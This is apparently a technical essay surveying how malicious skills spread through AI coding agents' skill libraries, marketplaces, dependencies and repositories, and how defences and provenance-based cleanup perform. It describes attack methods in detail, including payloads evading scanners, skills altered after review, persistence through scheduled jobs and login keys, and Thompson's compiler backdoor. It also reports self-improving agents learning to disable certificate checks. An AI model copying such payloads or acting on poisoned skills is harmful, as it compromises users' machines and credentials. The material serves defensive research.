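The model predicted growth in all six cases, but only two infections grew. Some of the overestimate was inevitable because Qwen3 started with 34.6% of its tasks infected, and that share could not rise sevenfold even once. *Share-Borne AI Virus* likewise found that the reproduction number fell below one as uninfected agents ran out.

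DeepSeek is the more instructive failure, because the prediction was well above one but the infection almost vanished. The error came from how the researchers measured $q$. They added each malicious skill DeepSeek had written to the original library on its own and counted the tasks that retrieved it, an average of 12.3. In the takedown test, the same skill competed for five retrieval places with the remaining harmless helpers and everything else DeepSeek had written since, and it was never retrieved. That made $q$ zero, so $\rho$ was zero too, however readily the agent copied.

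They can rule out one other explanation, that agents are warier of their own malicious skills than of the attacker's. The four models that did see their own malicious skills copied from them at 1.01 to 1.44 times the rate for the planted skills. They haven't established which entries crowded out DeepSeek's malicious skills, but they suspect the harmless skills that DeepSeek wrote in the same period. The idea that the malicious skills were too narrow doesn't quite fit, because when tested alone they also matched tasks outside the original set.

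When malicious code stops spreading, it is hard to tell whether the skill library is clean. The spread can stop because better-matching skills outrank the malicious ones, some of which may still be stored. If an operator then deletes many of the better-matching skills or changes the retriever, the agent could start retrieving the malicious ones again.

### A warning in the system prompt

Checks designed for skills submitted by attackers mostly miss the copies of malicious code that agents write into new skills. Wu and colleagues tested a blocklist that named every planted skill, and it caught none of 275 malicious skills that agents had written. A code scanner caught 85% of them, but a one-line change to the payload cut that to 7%. A classifier for prompt injection caught 11% and wrongly flagged 43% of the agents' clean skills.

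Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on any defence that examines only what the attacker submitted and which skills the agent calls. Such a defence can keep a planted skill from reaching the agent, but if it lets the skill through, the model receives the same text as it would with no defence and so copies it with the same probability.

Their first proposal is a short, fixed warning in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It takes effect when the agent reads a retrieved skill. The warning describes the kind of boilerplate the attack uses, says that it may be a sign of tampering, and tells the agent to write only the code the task needs. This lowers $c$ in the formula.

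With the warning in place, the infection rate was at most 1.8% for each of the six models, both on the 153 tasks and on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. No payload contacted the test server. The worst result in the main tests was 6.7%, or one of Devstral's 15 pytest tasks. The researchers then rewrote the boilerplate in several ways to get around the warning, but the rate with DeepSeek never exceeded 1.3%.

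The warning has to be specific. Two vaguer warnings, which advised caution without telling the agent to omit such boilerplate, left the rate at 30.1% and 31.4%. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they told agents to be careful with existing code or to follow good security practice. Secure solutions became more common, but a gap of 11 to 32 percentage points between secure and insecure projects remained. A warning that works because it describes one form of attack may be much less effective against another. Wu and colleagues did not test their warning against the bare payload, which DeepSeek copied in 11.1% of tasks.

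They also did not test an attacker who knows the exact warning and can keep revising the attack against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two similar defences, which change how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks revised in response to results succeeded more than 95% of the time.

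The warning also makes agents copy harmless code less often. The largest drop was DeepSeek's, from 13.7% of tasks to 2.0%. Sun and colleagues found the same side effect in their web applications, where a caution about existing code also reduced the benefit of secure examples. Wu and colleagues report no significant loss in task completion, but they counted a task as complete if the agent submitted something within its limit of 15 steps. That measure doesn't show whether the solution was right, or whether skills that copy less code are as useful in later tasks, which is where a loss in self-improvement would appear.

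### A signed quarantine

The second proposal doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to prefer that. In its tests of attempts to extract secrets from a model's prompt, every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary software outside the model held through 15,000 attacks.

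Wu and colleagues divide the library into two levels. The retriever offers the agent only skills that a trusted curator has cryptographically signed and entered in a log. Skills that the agent writes go into quarantine, which the retriever doesn't search. This sets $q$ to zero for every copy the agent makes, so those copies can't produce further copies.

They prove that the chance of the agent retrieving one of its own quarantined skills is negligible, whichever model it uses and whatever the malicious code looks like. To get round the gate, the agent would have to forge a signature or add an entry to the curator's log, and they assume it can do neither. They also assume that quarantined code can't reach the model by any other route, such as an error message or a memory summary. This second assumption is hard to meet, since in the running example the agent would see the malicious download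 again whenever it opened the build script it had committed to the project.

The gate also does nothing about the first infection. If the curator signs a planted skill by mistake, the agent can go on copying it at the original rate in every round, although the copies don't add to the total. Quarantine begins only after the agent has finished writing, and by then it may have run the payload. When Wu and colleagues tried a different filter that blocked malicious skills when they were saved, none entered the library, but the payload had already contacted the test server in 49 of the 153 tasks.

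The strict version of the gate costs the agent its ability to learn from skills it has written. How much that matters depends on how good they are. Skills that an agent writes without further testing seem to be worth very little:

- In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much skills help agents, they lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skills. Curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.
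- In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), which used finance tasks, they raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.371, a difference that could be chance. Curated skills raised it to 0.528.

An operator who quarantined skills like these would lose almost nothing, and might even gain.

Self-written skills can be more useful when the agent tests and revises them. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent diagnosed failures, proposed changes to a skill and submitted each version to an independent reviewer. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the agent succeeded 60.7% of the time with the resulting skills, compared with 45.5% with no skills, 42.9% with untested self-written skills and 56.4% with skills curated by people. Quarantining the tested skills would lower the success rate by about 15 points, or by about 4 if the curator could replace them with human-written ones. Neither figure includes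 what a library like Voyager's might lose over many tasks, as new skills build on old ones.

A practical compromise is to let the curator review quarantined skills and sign the good ones. Safety then depends on the curator's error rate instead of a mathematical guarantee. Reviewing only skills that have already proved useful would reduce the workload, but the review must also check for malice. The reviewer used by Tao and colleagues rejects skills that make no substantive change, are never used or don't work as written. Like Voyager's check, it could pass a skill that does its job and also leaks credentials. Once the curator signed that skill, the retriever would offer it to the agent as a trusted example.

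## Installed skills and generated code outside the library

Most people who use skills have no curator. They install packages that strangers publish on public marketplaces, and each installation puts a copy on the user's machine. If a marketplace takes down a malicious skill, the copy stays, along with any files, software or login keys the agent added while using it. EvoMal's takedown test showed that malicious code can keep spreading inside a library after the original skill is gone. Malicious code outside the library can keep running even if no agent retrieves a skill again.

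### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026, about three months after skills first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A pattern search, supported by a language model that read the skills' instructions, flagged 4,287 as potentially malicious. They ran each of these in an isolated container containing fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of those collected.

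There were far fewer than 157 attackers, because one publisher produced 85 of the skills from a single template, each posing as a different brand. Of the 632 harmful features the researchers catalogued, 84.2% were in the skills' written instructions and only 8.5% in program code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most a minute. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspected skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 missed attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired. If all of those were malicious, the total would be around 4,000, but a dormant trigger can have an innocent purpose, and most of the suspected skills the researchers had already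 rejected after manual review were harmless tools.

The registries removed or delisted all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. But the registries mainly index skills stored in public GitHub repositories, so delisting a skill can leave the repository online. It also leaves every installed copy in place.

The security company Zenity Labs found the same problem on another registry, skills.sh, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Attackers cloned existing skills, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but users had to delete installed copies by hand. Zenity says that one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, but this vendor figure counts installations rather than people, and Zenity couldn't say how many led to a theft.

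### Skills that change after review

A skill can also turn malicious without any change to its files. In a June 2026 demonstration, the security company AIR published a skill that sent agents to an outside web page for setup instructions. The page was harmless when scanners checked the skill. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had agents download and run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

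AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figure is unconfirmed and that AIR was launching a skill marketplace at the time. The weakness is better established, since the scanners examine only the submitted package, and Trail of Bits, another security company, had separately got malicious skills past several of them.

An operator who compared an installed copy of AIR's skill with the version that passed review would find no difference. Taking down the web page would prevent further downloads but wouldn't undo anything the script had already done.

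*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 879 attacks built from 71 skills. In 687 of them, the payload is present from the start and acts during a single task. In the other 192, the first task looks harmless, but a helper script alters the skill's stored files as that task finishes. The altered skill then does damage when the agent uses it for a later task.

The researchers tested eight combinations of agent software and model, and the table gives results for five. "Delayed" attacks are those that alter the skill first.

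| Agent and model | Immediate attacks that succeeded | Delayed attacks that succeeded | Refusals, immediate | Refusals, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 37.8% | 14.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 32.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

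Agents that often refused the immediate attacks seldom refused the delayed ones, probably because the first task contained little to object to. Opus 4.7's 9.4% understates its vulnerability because in many runs it never used the poisoned file. When it did, the delayed attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. Skill scanners detected between 5% and 69% of the delayed attacks, depending on the scanner and the model behind it.

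These results come from only 12 pairs of tasks and one method of altering files, so they provide little evidence of how common such attacks might become. Comparing the installed skill with the published version would reveal the alteration, but reinstalling the published version would bring back the script that made it, so the operator has to withdraw the skill altogether to clean up.

### What stays on the machine

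Withdrawing a skill does not remove what it has set up elsewhere. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal found several examples among skills for OpenClaw, an agent with access to the user's system. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes one that looked up odds on prediction markets and also opened a connection to an attacker's server. The connection ran as a separate process, so it could stay open after the agent finished its task and give the attacker live control of the machine.

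Another skill fetched a weather report, then tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that the machine accepts for remote login. If this works and the attacker can reach the machine's remote login service, the attacker no longer needs the agent.

A skill called wake-up contained instructions for agents to recruit other agents. It also had the agent's scheduler process a file every four hours, which kept the agent in contact with an outside server that could send new instructions. VirusTotal thought the content might be an art project or a social experiment, but an attacker could use the same arrangement. The installer for a fourth skill, devinism, wrote lines into files that OpenClaw reads at the start of every session. Deleting the skill's folder may leave those lines behind.

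VirusTotal is a vendor too, and it reported what these skills contained, without saying how many people had run them.

Each kind of leftover needs its own cleanup:

| What remains | Why it outlasts the skill | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Committed file | It is now part of the project | Revert the change in every branch and replace old working copies |
| Dependency | The project installs the package by name | Remove the name from the code and dependency lists, uninstall the package, and rebuild |
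| Configuration file | Agents or editors load it when they start | Restore a reviewed version before opening the project in those tools |
| Build output | The finished program already contains the code | Rebuild from clean source with clean tools and replace every deployed copy |
| Scheduled job | A scheduler starts it without the skill | Delete the job and the file it runs |
| Running process | It is already in the computer's memory | Disconnect the machine, remove anything that would restart the process, then stop it |
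| Stolen password or added login key | The attacker can use it from elsewhere | Revoke stolen credentials from a clean machine and delete any keys the attacker added |

If the attacker had live control, or the agent ran a downloaded script that nobody kept a copy of, the operator can't be sure of identifying every change. The safe course is to reinstall the machine from trusted media and restore only data the operator has checked. For an agent in a container, that means discarding the container and starting another from a clean image.

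### Dependencies that the agent chose

A dependency is outside software that a project uses and usually installs by name. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered skills so that coding models would add a package of the attacker's choice to otherwise ordinary programs. They call this dependency steering. The attacker changes only the skill's text, and can register the package under the chosen name in a public registry.

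The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, included the attacker's package in 62–100% of its answers, depending on the set of tasks. The smallest, Phi-4-mini, did so in 21–36%. These figures are best read as an upper limit for a well-hidden attack, because the researchers switched off the part of their method that favours inconspicuous wording. On one set of tasks, the largest model included the package in 87.5% of its answers when the skill just plainly recommended it. The experiments also ended once the models had generated the code, so they don't show how often a developer would notice the strange package before installing it.

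Deleting the skill does not remove references to the package from existing code. Even if the package is harmless now, its owner can release a malicious version later, and an ordinary rebuild may fetch it. The operator therefore needs to check every project the agent worked on while the skill was active, including those that appear to work normally.

### Copies in other repositories

Coding agents also read instructions from files inside a project. In September 2025, the security company HiddenLayer showed how an agent could itself spread a malicious instruction through these files. Its proof of concept, CopyPasta, disguised the instruction as text that every file had to include, much like the boilerplate in EvoMal. The agent then copied the instruction into the files it edited and could carry it into new repositories.

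CopyPasta was a demonstration, but vendors documented live outbreaks in 2026. In those, ordinary malware copied itself and used coding agents mainly to launch it. On June 3, a worm called Miasma published 57 malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, the worm also committed files directly to projects on GitHub. One commit, labelled as a routine update, added a malicious program and set five developer tools to run it automatically.

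A later version, Hades, needed only one stolen access token to commit configuration files to every repository that the token's owner could change. Opening an infected project in Claude Code or one of several other tools was enough to run the worm's credential stealer. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the vendor Pillar Security, says the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories that month.

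With these worms, the order of cleanup matters. The blog Hive Security points out that removing the malicious npm package is not enough, because the entries that start the payload are in the project's configuration files. A developer who opens the project in the usual coding tool to delete those entries may run the payload again. It is safer to inspect the files on an isolated machine, with a program that doesn't load project settings.

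Cleaning one project at a time can also fail. In a related outbreak, the start-up entries ran the credential stealer again and searched the machine for more projects to infect, according to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*. A single missed project could therefore reinfect the others and steal newly issued passwords. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) describes another wave, in August, that committed five files to every branch (a parallel version of a project) it could reach. A developer who repaired only the main branch would bring the payload back by switching to another.

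The agent's own skills can also undo a repair. Suppose the company in the running example restores its build script but leaves the poisoned skill in the library. At the next failing build, the agent follows the skill and adds the malicious download again. The company therefore has to withdraw the skill before it reverts the script.

### Clean source and an infected compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this problem in a 1984 lecture. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which the computer runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build the next one.

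*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) bases its argument on two facts. A program can produce a complete copy of its own source code, including any extra material inside it, and a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. To make the C compiler recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, Thompson first had to write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once a compiler built from that source was in place, the source could define the symbol by using the symbol itself. The number 11 was gone from the source, but each compiler passed it on to the next one it compiled.

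An attacker can use the same process to hide a payload:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this change.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker builds this altered compiler and installs the binary.
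4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both changes back each time it builds a new version of itself. It also puts the secret password into each new login program. The payload therefore survives recompiling, and reading the source won't reveal it. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never detected it.

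### Diverse double-compiling

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) develops a practical test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The test uses a second compiler of different origin. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's binary, $s_A$ the source code that supposedly produced it, and $T$ the second compiler, and let $c(s, X)$ be the binary that compiler $X$ produces from source $s$.

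Before the main test, the investigator checks that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself:

$$c(s_A, A) = A$$

Thompson's infected compiler could pass this check as well. The check only confirms that the build is repeatable. The investigator then compiles the same source twice, first with $T$ and then with the result:

$$B_1 = c(s_A, T), \qquad B_2 = c(s_A, B_1)$$

The binaries $B_1$ and $A$ will normally differ, because the two compilers translate programs differently. But if $s_A$ is the source of $A$, both are translations of the same program and should behave identically. They should therefore produce the same output when they compile $s_A$. $B_1$ produces $B_2$, and $A$ produces a copy of itself, so $B_2$ should match $A$ exactly.

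The suspect compiler never runs while the investigator makes $B_1$ and $B_2$, so it can't insert anything into them. If $A$ contains code that isn't in its source, $B_2$ won't match $A$.

The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't carry the same hidden payload for this source. It must also interpret the source the same way the suspect compiler does, and that source must define a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Even a date stamp in the binary can cause a harmless mismatch. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the small compiler tcc, with the widely used gcc as $T$.

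A match shows only that the binary contains nothing its source doesn't account for. The source could still be malicious, but people can now usefully review it. After a mismatch, the investigator needs to find the cause. $B_2$ may be a useful replacement, since it was built from the reviewed source without the suspect compiler.

### Agents that rewrite their own tools

Some coding agents now improve themselves by attempting a set of programming tasks, then editing their own instructions or tools to score better. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether an attacker who controls only the tasks could contaminate later versions of such an agent.

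In their poisoned tasks, the agent had to fetch data over a secure web connection, but every test server presented an untrusted certificate, so the agent could pass only by turning off the check that confirms a server's identity. The researchers then gave the resulting agents ordinary tasks with valid certificates, where turning off the check was unnecessary and would let an attacker intercept the connection.

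With a suitable model, all three systems the researchers tested learned the unsafe habit and applied it in all 30 attempts at the ordinary tasks. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, learned it only after the researchers changed its instructions to encourage tools that produce reusable code. It did not learn the habit when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the other two systems, SICA and Hyperagents, did with the same model.

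Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving itself on different tasks. The table shows how often the resulting agents still wrote unsafe code.

| System | After clean versions of the same tasks | After general security tasks | After tasks that penalised this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
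| SICA | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Only tasks written with knowledge of the flaw helped, and an operator who has just discovered an infection may not have that knowledge. Even with these tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA rewrote it to apply in fewer cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. With one agent per system, the exact rates matter less than the contrast between the columns.

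The mechanism is weaker than Thompson's, because the harmful instructions and tools were in the agents' own files, where a person could read them, and nothing would reinstate them once they were deleted. They survived because disabling the check didn't lower the agent's score, so later rounds of improvement were unlikely to remove them. An operator who has saved the original agent should be able to recover by restoring it and discarding the poisoned tasks, because neither the original software nor the model's weights had changed, and in a related test the original agents wrote no unsafe code in 15 attempts.

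Review by another model is less dependable. SICA's committee of three model-based reviewers let the unsafe instructions through. In one run, the agent described the behaviour as a security problem and proposed limiting it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the unsafe version stayed.

Wheeler's test doesn't carry over directly to these agents. A compiler's source determines what the compiler should do, so two correct translations of it must behave the same way. A request to improve a coding tool leaves many choices open, so two uninfected agents will usually write different programs, and even the same agent may write a different one the next time. A mismatch would therefore be normal and wouldn't show whether either agent was infected.

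An operator could instead ask two agents to build the same tool and compare how the results behave in tests. This may expose a difference worth investigating, but it is a much weaker check than an exact match because the tests may never reach the condition that triggers a payload. Using two different models is not enough, and the agents would also need to have learned from different material. In SICA, Qwen3.5-397B and Sonnet 4.5 both learned from the same poisoned tasks to disable the certificate check, so a comparison between them could have missed the problem because both wrote the same unsafe code.

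Wheeler's diverse double-compiling is still useful for the ordinary software around the agent. If the agent writes source code and a conventional compiler builds it, an investigator can use the method to check the compiler. If the compiler passes, whatever the agent contributed is in the source, where a reviewer can look for it.

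## Withdrawing every skill derived from a poisoned record

After repairing its build script, the company in the running example still has to find everything in the agent's stores that came from the poisoned page. It can do this by starting at the page and following the agent's provenance records. A text search would miss anything the agent has reworded, and a scanner would miss code it doesn't recognise.

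These records form a provenance graph. Each stored item is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means the agent used X to make Y. In the example, arrows lead from the page to the log of the repair, from the log to the memory note, the build skill and the fine-tuning batch, and from the batch to the adapter. If the agent copies the build skill's code into a testing tool, another arrow leads from the skill to the tool. Anyone who follows the arrows from the page will reach the tool, even if the agent wrote it weeks later for a different purpose.

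### What existing systems record

Some systems already keep part of this graph. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that writes skills from logs of successful tasks. Each part of a skill cites the logged events that support it. If someone deletes a log, the service immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable and schedules a repair. The service also records which logs it read without citing, but deleting one of those does not trigger an immediate withdrawal. Chalef and colleagues measured how much the skills help agents but did not measure how well deletion works.

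*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a wider rule in a shared memory system for teams of agents. When an agent writes a memory based on a message, the new entry inherits the identifiers of every memory the agent had retrieved and every source it could see. If one of those sources is poisoned, the system ranks its descendants lower and blocks high-risk actions that depend on them. It keeps them so that investigators can trace what happened.

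*MemTX* (2026) also traces the effects of a bad record on actions. When an operator retracts a record, the system revokes beliefs derived from it and quarantines summaries for rebuilding. It logs reversible tool actions as needing to be undone, but doesn't undo them itself, and logs irreversible ones as leaked.

These systems are ahead of common practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most provenance records are static logs kept for accountability, which deletion software can't readily follow. Summarising often destroys provenance links. Repair has had even less attention. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants.

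### How MemoRepair works

The most complete procedure so far is MemoRepair. Zhao, Dai and colleagues designed it for deleted records, corrected records and changes to an agent's tools (*MEMOREPAIR*, 2026). It starts from records that someone has already identified as bad.

1. It follows the arrows from the bad records to everything they lead to. It ignores links that only connect items on similar topics, because those links don't show that one item went into another.
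2. It withdraws the bad records and all their descendants before repairing anything.
3. It plans a replacement for each descendant. It can rerun a calculation, rewrite a summary or skill from material outside the withdrawn set, or apply unlearning to a skill stored as weights. Descendants without enough clean material get no replacement.
4. It decides which replacements are worth their cost.
5. It builds the chosen replacements, starting with those that others need. It tests each one and republishes those that pass. A replacement that fails stays out of use, along with anything that depends on it.

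Repairs took about half as long when the affected items weren't withdrawn first, but they all stayed in use during the repair.

A withdrawal also has to block retrieval, because labeling a record as revoked may not prevent it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined memory stores that keep records after marking them as revoked. Checking where such a record came from will not catch it, because its origin is genuine. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems, none of which enforced revocation in every case.

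### Choosing what to rebuild

Let $w_i$ be the value of replacing item $i$ and $c_i$ the cost. The variable $x_i$ is 1 if MemoRepair rebuilds the item and 0 if it doesn't. The system maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \le x_j \text{ for every prerequisite } j \text{ of } i$$

$\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts against value. Under the constraint, the system can rebuild an item only if it also rebuilds the affected items that item depends on. Another constraint rules out repairs the system can't carry out.

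Suppose a withdrawn set contains a summary S, a skill A that needs S, and a skill B that needs A. With $\lambda = 0.3$, their scores are:

| Item | Value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 5 | $1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.5$ |
| A | 4 | 4 | $4 - 0.3 \times 4 = 2.8$ |
| B | 1 | 6 | $1 - 0.3 \times 6 = -0.8$ |

Only A has a positive score, but A needs S. Rebuilding both gives a total of 2.3, which is better than rebuilding nothing. Adding B would lower the total to 1.5, so B stays withdrawn. If each item were evaluated separately, S would be rejected and A could not be rebuilt.

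Listing every possible plan works for three items, but each extra item can double the number of plans. MemoRepair avoids this by turning the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly. Imagine a network of pipes running from a source to a drain:

- A pipe leads from the source to each item with a positive score, with a capacity equal to the score.
- A pipe leads from each item with a negative score to the drain, with a capacity equal to the size of the score.
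- A pipe of unlimited capacity leads from each item to each of its prerequisites.

A cut divides the items into a group on the source's side, which the system will rebuild, and a group on the drain's side, which it won't. The cut's capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the source's side to the drain's. If A were on the source's side and S on the drain's, the cut would cross a pipe of unlimited capacity, so the minimum cut never puts an item in the group to be rebuilt without its prerequisites.

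| Items rebuilt | Total score | Cost of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 |
| S | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| S and A | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| S, A and B | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The score and the cost add up to 2.8 in every row because the cost consists of the positive scores a plan gives up and the negative scores it accepts. The cut with the lowest cost is therefore the best plan. This shortcut depends on weighing cost through $\lambda$. If the operator set a fixed budget instead, the choice would become a form of the knapsack problem, which is much harder to solve exactly.

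At $\lambda = 0.1$, B's score rises to 0.4 and MemoRepair rebuilds all three items. Above about 0.56, S and A together are no longer worth repairing, and everything stays withdrawn. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 because the extra repairs gained at lower values took much more work in their tests. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* that the same setting kept all 2,659 candidates in a different test, so the selection saved no work.

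*When Evidence Changes* notes that MemoRepair takes the values and costs as given. Poor estimates will make it restore the wrong items, but they shouldn't put a poisoned original back into use, because anything it doesn't choose stays withdrawn.

### Results on ToolBench and MemoryArena

Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and MemoryArena, which tests memory across long, multi-session tasks. After each deletion, correction or tool change, they measured what share of the affected items the agent could still use. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of them usable, compared with 0% for MemoRepair.

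The 0% follows from the design, because if the graph is complete, withdrawing everything derived from the bad record leaves none of it in use. A simpler method that withdrew everything and rebuilt nothing also scored 0%. The six other systems, including Mem0 and Zep's Graphiti, have no step for withdrawing descendants. The amount of useful material MemoRepair could restore is more informative than the 0%.

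Deletion is the closest of the three cases to a purge. On ToolBench, MemoRepair republished 22.4% of the items for which it had planned a replacement. Attempting every feasible repair would have raised this to 24.6%, but MemoRepair did only 61% of the repair work that would have required. On MemoryArena, it republished 5.1%, compared with an achievable 5.5%. Both figures are low because most records and answers there needed the deleted source as an input. After corrections, MemoRepair republished more, 45.1% on ToolBench and 33.1% on MemoryArena, because it had a corrected record to work from. A poisoned page usually has no corrected version, so an operator should expect to lose most of what the agent made from it.

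It is less clear how much that loss would hurt. Zhao and colleagues estimated it with a formula based on how many of the affected items in a task lacked a replacement or were still in use in their old form. After deletions on ToolBench, the score fell 1.60 points with MemoRepair and 1.96 points when they withdrew everything without rebuilding. The 0.36-point gap is small, and it comes from the formula rather than from agents attempting the tasks.

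Replacements also need thorough testing. A format check alone passed 88.6% of bad replacements, a task-performance check alone passed 29.8%, and the full set of checks passed none. However, these experiments involved outdated information, with no attacker trying to get a payload through.

### Skills stored as weights

For skills stored as weights, MemoRepair uses machine unlearning. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter for ToolLLaMA-7B, a model trained to use the tools in ToolBench. Without repair, the adapter suppressed only 8.7% of the material it was supposed to forget, and every later action used outdated information.

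An unlearning method called LUNE raised suppression to 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information because the old summaries and procedures were still available. Withdrawing those stored items without changing the weights reduced that share to zero, but suppression was only 12.5%. With both repairs, suppression reached 86.4% and no later actions used the outdated information.

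They also compared seven unlearning methods with retraining the adapter without the deleted data:

| Method | Deleted material suppressed | Other abilities retained | Repaired skills that passed validation | Computing time (LUNE = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| OOO | 87.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% | 1.4 |
| SBU | 86.9% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
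| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| NPO | 81.7% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |
| SimNPO | 80.4% | 90.7% | 75.8% | 1.2 |
| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

Even retraining without the deleted data scored below 100%, so the test probably picks up some behaviour that the adapter didn't learn from that data. LUNE's 86.4% is fairly close to retraining's score, and LUNE took about an eighth of the computing time. The result is weaker evidence about attacks, because a backdoor could pass these tests, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that unlearning erases the data exactly. If the payload may be in an adapter, detaching the adapter is safer than unlearning.

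### Missing arrows

MemoRepair's guarantee depends on a complete graph. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the arrows, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8% in use. The effect is large because one missing arrow can hide an item and everything made from it.

A missed item can also contaminate the repair. MemoRepair treats everything outside the withdrawn set as clean, so it may use an infected skill it missed to build a replacement. The new skill could then pass validation and return to the library with the payload inside.

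In an attack, arrows are unlikely to be missing at random. A system that adds an arrow only when the agent calls or cites a skill would record no parent for copied code, such as the code the agent copies in EvoMal. *MemTX* says that "a derivation never written down is never repaired", and this limitation applies to any cleanup of this kind.

Another approach, used in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), is to have a second model estimate how much each source influenced a new item, as a weight between 0 and 1. The item inherits an "untrusted" label from a source only if that source's weight is above a threshold. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker can try to avoid the label by getting the model to assign a lower weight.

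Ouyang and Hou show how the label can get lost. Suppose the weight is 0.9 after the first rewriting and falls by 30% with each later one. After five rewritings it is about 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the final item counts as trusted. An attacker can also succeed with one rewriting if the poisoned source gets a weight of 0.2 while trusted sources score highly. These cases used preset weights, so they show where the method fails but not how often a real model would give such scores.

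Stricter settings stopped all the tested failures. One of these settings blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows.

### The cost of counting every retrieved skill

The system can avoid judging which skills influenced a new one by drawing an arrow to it from every skill the agent had in view when writing it. This catches all copying within the library, because the agent can't imitate a skill it never saw and the retriever can record exactly which skills it supplied. To cover other routes, the system would also have to log the project files, web pages and error messages the agent read.

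Withdrawing every new skill that has a planted one among its parents also removes clean skills, because agents see planted skills much more often than they copy them. In the EvoMal test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saved one new skill per task, the agent saw a planted skill on 120 of the 153 tasks (78.4%) but copied one on only 64 (41.8%). An operator would therefore withdraw all 64 copies along with 56 clean skills, so nearly half the withdrawals would be needless. For GPT-OSS, which copied less often, about three quarters would be needless.

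The number of skills withdrawn needlessly grows with each generation, because every skill derived from one of them is withdrawn too. Even without that effect, Wu and colleagues found that the share of tasks with a malicious skill in view rose from 78% towards 100% over five rounds while the planted skills stayed listed. A cleanup at that stage would withdraw almost everything the agent had written recently. An attacker might even want this, since a few planted skills, once discovered, could cause the agent to lose most of its library.

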